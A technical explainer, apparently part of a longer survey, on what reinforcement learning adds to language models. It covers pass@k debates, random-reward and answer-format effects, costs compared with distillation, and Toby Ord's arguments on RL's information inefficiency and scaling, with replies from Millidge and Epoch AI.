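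With these changes, Chung and Du trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, in 7.3 hours for $4.71. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 13.4% to 43.0%. Six published models trained from the same starting point averaged 42.1%, and Chung and Du estimate that the cheapest cost $54. The two best, at 45.0% and 45.2%, cost an estimated $112 and $944.

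Much of the saving comes from the price of the hardware. In a separate speed test, 100 training steps with PocketRL took 1.8 hours and cost $4.99 on an H100, compared with 2.2 hours and $1.40 on the RTX 5090. The lower memory use matters mainly because it lets the model fit on the cheaper card. A comparison within the same software better shows what the new compression method adds. A run with random directions cost $7.93 and scored 41.8%, while ordinary training on two H100s cost $46.42 and scored 40.1%. Chung and Du did not expect ordinary training to do worse, and suggest that compression may stop the model from fitting noise in the rewards.

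PocketRL also saves memory with larger models. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on four RTX 5090s for about $24, against $103 for the next cheapest system, which needed eight H100s. An AI agent working on a research platform found both main techniques and wrote the original software. Chung and Du then repeated and extended its experiments.

All of these results are for mathematics, and the speed tests limited answers to 3,000 tokens. Longer answers need larger caches, which would soon use up the 32 GB on a consumer card. PocketRL also saves memory by sharing one set of weights between generation and training, so it can't run both at the same time, which is what makes AReaL and PipelineRL fast. On a single GPU, this slows training only slightly. The speed test had 128 answers per step, about as many as Piché and colleagues found an H100 could generate at once before its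 output stopped rising in proportion to the number of answers.

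## Since April 2025: the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds, and when distillation is cheaper

Faster training systems make each rollout cheaper, but the value of RL also depends on what a model learns from its rollouts. In April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University argued that RL with automatic checking mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Others disagreed, and new results on both sides were still appearing in late 2026. The dispute affects budgets because a developer who wants a small model to gain new abilities may do better to distill them from a stronger model.

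### Pass@k

Most of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of 92% on that problem. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But the base model scores higher once each model gets seven or more attempts per problem. With 128 attempts, the base model scores 96% and the RL model scores 50%, because the RL model never solves B.

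In practice, researchers generate n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

### The April 2025 finding

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared published RL models with the models they were trained from. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME. They generated up to 1,024 answers per problem.

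The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

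| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4, or about 36 problems. Changing the algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave pass@1 scores between 23.8% and 28.1%, although DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the others.

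The RL models also solved few problems that the base models could not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current RL methods can achieve.

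That is a broad conclusion to draw from these models, many of which were trained only on MATH and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The Decoder quoted Lambert as saying that such data is good for controlled experiments but "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training".

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning behind each answer several times.

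They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL with the DAPO method. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the RL model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems came out after the base model's training ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

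Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49. In GRPO, sound reasoning has an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.41) / 0.49 = +1.0, and faulty reasoning has −0.4. But a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning still earns a positive advantage, and the researchers found many such answers even late in training.

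Lucky guesses explain only part of the April 2025 result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also caught up with the models trained by reinforcement learning in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

### Longer runs and harder problems

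Another reply was that the RL runs had been too short and too narrow. Researchers at Nvidia made this argument in May 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which trained a model for longer and on more kinds of task. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of problems the model could solve under ProRL kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but levelled off on others.

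More training steps alone don't explain that result, since they lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' run. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the choice of problems matters more than the number of steps. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it concentrates the model on a few familiar solutions, which can make the model lose rare solutions to other problems.

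They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, going through the set 20 times. The last three quarters of training, from the fifth pass to the twentieth, raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During the run, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. Some of the apparent gains could be chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues got a more convincing result in a second experiment, where they trained only on problems the model had just failed eight times out of eight. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so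 they used a fixed reward of −1 for each wrong answer, which pushes the model away from its usual mistakes.

They built a method on this idea that gives most weight to problems the model fails and ignores those it solves reliably.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 93.0% |
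| MATH-500 | New method | 75.6% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 22.6% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | New method | 9.9% | 20.7% | 26.2% | 63.3% |

The base model overtook GRPO between four and eight attempts on MATH-500 and at about 16 on AIME 2025. The new method kept its lead but lost a point or two of pass@1. Its 10-point advantage at 256 attempts on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems.

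In these results, GRPO was worth roughly one extra attempt per question. The base model's pass@2 on MATH-500 was 76.2%, so one attempt by the trained model was about as good as two by the base model, and the same holds on AIME 2025. The hypothetical RL run in the first section took 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, as much arithmetic as generating 65 billion tokens with the same model. If RL saves one attempt per question, a busy service would soon save more compute than the training used. A second attempt is also useful only to users who can tell which answer is right, and many can't.

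A few dozen worked examples from a teacher can make RL more effective. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then added three rounds in which the model learned from worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond its limit before RL continued. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models'. The worked solutions gave RL some successes to reinforce on problems where it previously had none.

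Results from the autumn of 2026 are still mixed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL solved 29 word problems that the base model had got wrong, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems, as those percentages suggest, the drop in pass@64 is one problem.

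*AuXSpec* (2026) gives the clearest example of the opposite. It used RL to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After 256 attempts, the RL model had solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reported an earlier exception, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that stayed at least 13 points above its base model up to 128 attempts.

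A likely explanation is that RL adds more where the starting model is weak. Qwen's models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and probably on far fewer formal specifications. *AuXSpec* cites ProRL for the same pattern.

### Random rewards and misread answers

Some of the gains in pass@1 did not depend on rewarding correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random and incorrect rewards often failed to produce gains in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

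Updates from random rewards should cancel out on average, but the clipping in GRPO can bias them toward whatever the model already does most often. The upper limit restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. With ε at 0.2, however, a token that starts with a probability of 0.90 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies to it. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing code without running it. Shao and colleagues found that the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and these answers tended to be right more often.

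Other researchers suspected that the model had memorised the test. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the idea with newly generated arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on them.

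Memorisation may not fully explain the gains from random rewards either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help without contamination, and that the bias from clipping is too small to account for the gains. The cause is still unsettled, but a large improvement on an old benchmark with a Qwen model is weak evidence that RL taught the model any mathematics.

The way software reads answers can also distort the measured gains from RL. Scoring software often looks for the final answer inside a box made with a formatting command, and may miss a correct answer elsewhere in the text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored the answers that four 7-billion-parameter models gave on general multiple-choice tests before and after RL on mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with standard software, but 4.0 points with software that also read answers outside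 the box. By Lyu's pooled measure, 82% of the reported gain came from the format. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from the format.

Lyu found little distortion in mathematics, where both models in his pairs usually boxed their answers. But base-model scores in mathematics also vary between studies. Shao and colleagues reported a MATH-500 score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before RL, while Chen, Zheng and colleagues, who accepted a correct answer in any box, measured 64.5%. After RL, the two groups' models scored almost the same, 78.5% and 77.5%, so the reported gains were 29 and 13 points. The groups' prompts and sampling settings may explain part of that difference.

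### How early in pretraining RL begins to help

If RL depends on what the base model has already learned, it should have no effect before some point in pretraining. To find that point, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical sources, and ran RL on copies saved along the way (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, June 2026).

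RL began to help after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, a fifth of the 20 billion that is best for a model of this size by a common rule of thumb. At that point, RL raised the score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The early gains were unreliable, because with some random seeds, RL runs that started between 4 and 10 billion tokens never improved. The reported scores leave those runs out. After 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL.

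On the harder MATH problems, RL alone was less effective than SFT. To improve RL's results, Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining text, which made the gain from RL much larger. They also tried a model with four times as many parameters, which scored higher but gained no more from RL. By the 6N rule, the extra text added 20% to the pretraining compute and the larger model added 300%. For a developer who plans to use RL, well-chosen pretraining data looks like a better use of compute than a larger model.

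The experiments also bear on the April 2025 dispute. RL applied directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, so Bansal and colleagues attributed the loss of variety to SFT. SFT can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had no SFT stage. Their base models also often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models. *AuXSpec*, however, found a large expansion after SFT.

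In these experiments, SFT also lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged.

### SWE-2: more RL on a model that had already had a lot

Most of these experiments used small models and old benchmarks. In a more current case, Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, ran more RL on Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already been through extensive RL for programming. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes the resulting model. The table includes Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for comparison.

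| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain in points | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 | 55.8% |

Cognition describes the gain as 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was already high, so a gain of 4.5 points removed 38% of the failures. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, but the gains on the other three are similar.

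Cognition also trained the model to work more cheaply. The reward was

R = S − λC

where S is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets the penalty. With λ at 0.1 per dollar, a success that costs $2 earns 0.8 and one that costs $5 earns 0.5. Cognition used a different λ for each level of effort that a user can select, and trained all the levels in one run.

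These are average scores, so they don't show whether Kimi K3 could have found the same solutions with more attempts. Customers who pay for each attempt benefit either way. Even after the additional RL, SWE-2 scored 28.5 points below Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, a gap almost five times as large as the gain from that RL.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes solutions and the student learns from them by SFT. DeepSeek did this with the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1.

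*DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with direct RL on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The distilled version scored 72.6% without any RL of its own. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model produced sound reasoning too rarely for RL to work well, while the teacher's solutions provided it directly. The DAPO team later narrowed the gap with better RL methods, reporting just over 50% from the same base model.

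Distillation can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a pass@k well above the base model's at every number of attempts. Variety in the examples seems to matter. When Bansal and colleagues used about 23 worked solutions per problem for SFT instead of one, SFT beat RL at pass@8 and pass@32.

Reinforcement learning and distillation need different resources. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, note that Qwen3's first RL stage used fewer than 4,000 questions, but selecting them and training on them took a great deal of computing. Distillation needs many long worked solutions but little computing once they exist. If R1's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, two passes over them with a 32-billion-parameter student would take 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1,400 H800 GPU-hours at 30%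 utilisation. That would cost about $2,900 at $2 an hour. Wen and colleagues' attempt to reproduce DAPO on a model of the same size used 32 AMD GPUs for more than two weeks, or at least 10,750 GPU-hours, and reached about 44% on AIME 2024.

### On-policy distillation

A student that only reads its teacher's solutions never learns how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers, as in RL. The teacher then gives its own probability for each token the student chose, and the student minimises

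L(θ) = E[ Σₜ ( log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_T(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ) ]

Here π_θ is the student, π_T the teacher, x the prompt, yₜ the token at position t, and y₍<ₜ₎ the text before it. The average is over answers the student writes, which makes L the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token adds log 10 = 2.3 to the loss, a sign that the student went wrong there. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher 0.8, it contributes −1.4.

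Each token therefore gets its own feedback, whereas GRPO gives a whole answer one score. The teacher avoids slow generation by processing a finished answer in one parallel pass, but this pass still adds computation. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, generating, checking and learning from a token takes about 128 billion FLOP, twice as many as RL without a teacher, so the method saves money only if the student needs far fewer tokens.

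In Alibaba's experiments for Qwen3, on-policy distillation improved a model more than RL did, in about a tenth of the GPU-hours. The 2025 Qwen3 technical report compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Distillation also improved pass@64, which RL did not.

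### Paying for the teacher

The 1,800 hours leave out the cost of training the teacher, just as the 1,400 hours in the R1 estimate leave out R1. For a developer who can download a suitable teacher, that cost is somebody else's. For one who has to train the teacher first, distillation is cheaper than direct RL only if

n × (D − d) > T

where n is the number of students, D the cost of direct RL on one student, d the cost of distilling into it, and T the cost of the teacher. R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on top of its base model. With D at 10,750 hours, as in the DAPO reproduction, and d at 1,400, DeepSeek would need 16 students to break even. With D at 96,561, the figure for Olmo 3's final RL run, it would need two. The calculation treats all GPU-hours as equal and gives no credit for the distilled models' higher scores. It also charges the whole teacher to the students, although DeepSeek wanted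 R1 for its own sake.

The teacher also has to be better than the student at the task. A company with the strongest model in a field has no better model to distill from, so it has to find improvements by RL or some other method. On-policy distillation further requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, which are easy to get with open weights and often impossible to get from a closed model.

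In 2026, several developers began training their own teachers for this purpose. The method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. As Lambert describes it, the developer makes several copies of one fine-tuned model and uses RL to turn each into a specialist in a field such as mathematics or programming. A single student then learns from all of them, with each specialist giving feedback in its own field. According to Lambert, Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it.

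The specialists can train separately, so a problem in one run doesn't have to delay the others, and improving one skill is less likely to damage another. But the developer has to pay for RL on every specialist and then for the distillation. Kimi K3 needed a separate specialist for each combination of field and effort level, so five fields and three levels, for example, would require 15 RL runs. Cognition used a single run for SWE-2 instead of training specialists, but it started from Kimi K3, whose developer had already paid for them.

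## Autumn 2025: the argument that reinforcement learning is inherently inefficient

Distillation gives a model feedback on every token, while RL with automatic checking usually gives it one score for a whole answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that this difference would limit RL. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (September 2025), he estimated that an hour of RL gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information to learn from than an hour of pretraining. A month later he argued from OpenAI's published charts that extra RL compute brings poor returns, and that most further gains would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

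### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from seeing the next token of a text. Once it knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. Well into pretraining, it can predict most text fairly accurately, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain.

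In RL on a pass-or-fail task, the model writes the whole answer and then receives at most one bit of information. Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable answer length for models of o1's generation, and he guesses a million for tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more.

| | Bits per token | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, later stages | 3 | – |
| RL, 10,000-token answers | at most 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
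| RL, million-token answers | at most 0.000001 | 3 million times |

Ord's range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 is therefore rough, and its lower end fits answers of only about 330 tokens. The gap is wider when measured in GPU-hours, because generation uses the hardware poorly. In the first section's worked example, a token of RL takes about three times as many GPU-hours as a token of pretraining.

One bit is also the most that a pass-or-fail rollout can provide. If the model solves the task with probability p, the average information in the result is the entropy

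H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the model's probability of success, p, is 0.5, each rollout yields 1 bit of information. At p = 0.01, a success yields 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts on average, and each failure yields only 0.014 bits because the model was almost certain to fail. The average is 0.08 bits per rollout. It is the same at p = 0.99, so rollouts also yield little information when training takes a model from fairly reliable to very reliable.

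The curve of information per rollout against pass rate is fairly flat in the middle. For groups of eight answers, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives 1 bit per rollout when four are correct, 0.81 when two are, and 0.54 when one is. A developer therefore doesn't need problems that the model solves exactly half the time.

The same arithmetic shows why RL comes after pretraining. Suppose the right answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 1%. A text containing that answer provides log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the model gets on average from guessing and learning whether it was right. At 50%, both provide 1 bit. For an untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens, the text provides about 17 bits and a guess provides about 0.0002 on average.

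### How much a bit is worth

Ord's count is sound as an upper limit, but it does not measure learning. As Ord acknowledges, a model may not absorb all the information it receives, and much of the text on the web, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use.

His only check on the pretraining figure is weak. He assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token if each parameter holds 32 bits. That matches his estimate, but it measures how much information the weights could hold, not how much training stored in them.

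Actual RL runs provide very few bits of feedback. Thinking Machines counted one bit per answer in a run on MATH with about 10,000 problems and 32 answers per problem, for a total of 320,000 bits. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers in training, so it received at most 5.3 million bits of feedback, or about two thirds of a megabyte. Its accuracy on AIME still rose by more than 60 points, so large improvements evidently don't require many bits.

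This is not a contradiction, because some bits matter much more than others. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the example of a developer who trains eight models and keeps the best. The choice conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but even one bit can be enough to distinguish a perfect model from a poor one.

The fullest reply to Ord's first essay is Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Millidge at first agreed with Ord and was puzzled that RL still produced clear gains, sometimes within ten steps. His explanation is that pretraining provides a large amount of information about predicting text, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, while the few bits from RL all concern success at the task. He supports this by comparing RL with repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers. The two methods train on much the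 same text, but fine-tuning gives feedback on every token, so by Ord's count it should work much better. Millidge reports that it does worse.

Millidge calls his account speculative, and describing the reward as "all signal" is too generous. The reward targets the right goal, but the update is still noisy because every token in an answer gets the same score.

### Learning with 13 parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by restricting how much a model could change. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained only a handful of numbers. Each number controlled the strength of a fixed random change to the weights, and many layers shared the same numbers. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

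The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, where the untrained model scored 76%.

| Trained parameters | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. With RL, features that lead to correct answers correlate with high rewards, and the effects of the others cancel out over many samples.

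The 15-point gain probably overstates how much the model learned from training 13 parameters. The paper also lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model before training, taken from another group's tests, so some of the gain may come from the prompt or the answer format. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion. The SFT runs used solutions the model had not written, which Morris and colleagues acknowledge may affect the comparison.

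A change that fits in 208 bits can't contain much new mathematics, so it must mostly make better use of what the model already knew. Millidge explains RL's dependence on a strong base model in the same way. In his view, RL can solve tasks that lie a few bits away from the base model but could never teach a language from scratch. "Mid-training" on examples of the desired behaviour helps because the model then succeeds often enough for the rewards to be informative, and because it has less left to learn. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that adding mathematical text to pretraining made RL much more effective.

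### Adding feedback, and the question of breadth

Another way around Ord's limit is to provide more than one bit of information per rollout. Ord considers partial credit and notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Feedback on each token can carry much more information, because the maximum grows with the length of the answer. *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a method of this kind, says that distillation with token-level feedback reaches the same performance as pass-or-fail RL in 10 to 100 times fewer updates.

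In Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3, on-policy distillation used about a tenth of the GPU-hours of RL. If the bit count determined GPU-hours, the reduction would have been by a factor of thousands. Ord's ratio is therefore a poor guide to how many GPU-hours a developer would save by switching methods.

Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills deeply. DeepMind's early game-playing agents reached superhuman level at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so a better score on one benchmark used to indicate improvement on other tasks. He expects this to become less true as RL takes up a larger share of training, and he expects fewer abilities to emerge that surprise even a model's developers.

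Millidge also expects uneven abilities, but disputes the contrast with pretraining. He thinks pretraining does not generalise far either and only appears to because its text covers so much. If he is right, a developer could broaden the abilities RL produces by adding more kinds of task, but would have to build them.

### What Ord read from OpenAI's charts

Ord's second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), turns from theory to results. OpenAI had published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and the other against the compute used to answer. Neither had numbers on its compute axis, but Ord inferred from the logarithmic spacing that each covered about a hundredfold increase, and a labelled version later confirmed this. A chart from the launch of o3 extended the RL curve. The table gives his readings and the slope calculated from them.

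| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, answering | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Each tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in answering compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more answering compute. RL compute adds 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so the same 60-point gain takes 60 / 16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times more RL compute. On the o3 chart, the figure is about 7,400 times. Ord treats the RL slope as exactly half and gets 10,000 times. His general rule is that matching a k-fold increase in answering compute takes a k²-fold increase in RL compute.

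The rule predicts that using ten times as much RL compute has the same benefit as using about three times (√10) as many tokens. On one of OpenAI's charts, o3 did match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. Ord finds the same factor of three between o3 and GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, but that comparison can't confirm the rule because he has to assume that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute.

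The evidence for the answering slope is reasonably broad. Ord finds about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME, a mathematics contest, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The evidence for the RL slope is narrower, consisting of two charts from one company, both for AIME. The charts are not fully independent because o1's training appears in both, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

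Ord also says that the poor returns fit his earlier argument about information, but the connection is weaker than it looks. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than another method for every gain, its line on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but keep the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training continued.

Answers that get longer during training could have that effect. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope against compute is then half what it would be with answers of constant length. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily during training. If this explanation is right, developers could recover some of the slope by controlling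 answer length.

### Longer answers and the end of cheap gains

Ord argues that RL helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer answers. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably trained from. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from writing answers about 30 times as long.

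Training is a one-off expense, but long answers add to the cost of every use. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but that using them at full strength could cost 30 times as much per question.

He thinks RL was still good value at first. If going from o1 to o3 raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL added only about 9%. But once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from xAI suggested that RL for its Grok 4 had reached the same cost as pretraining in July 2025.

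Ord's rule implies a break-even point for additional RL. Ten times as much RL lets a model reach the same score with about 32% of the tokens, which saves 68% of the compute used for answering. If pretraining takes one unit of compute, raising RL from 0.01 to 0.1 units adds 0.09 units and saves compute overall if answering would otherwise take more than 0.13. Raising RL from 1 to 10 units adds 9 units and saves compute overall only if answering would otherwise take more than 13, over six times the total training compute before the increase. A very popular model might reach that figure, but most would not.

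Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. This is the essay's most dramatic number and its least secure. He starts from estimates that using 100 times more compute for training helps about as much as using 1,000 times more for answering, and then squares the 1,000. One of those estimates comes from a study of board games, and squaring magnifies any error, so if the true figure were 300 instead of 1,000, RL compute would have to grow 90,000-fold.

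Ord softened his forecast slightly within weeks. In the October version, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from 10 times more RL. The November preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more.

### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepted part of the argument. For a task that a model can already solve with enough attempts or a long enough answer, using more compute at answering time often does seem more efficient than more RL. But RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of answering compute. Answering compute cannot replace RL on those tasks, so a rule that compares the two at equal scores leaves out RL's main benefit. The pass@k dispute is about how many such tasks exist.

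Epoch AI mainly objects that the data behind the RL slope are thin. It also doubts that the slope is fixed. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute carefully while it was a small part of the budget. In a later study of fitted scaling curves, a better recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

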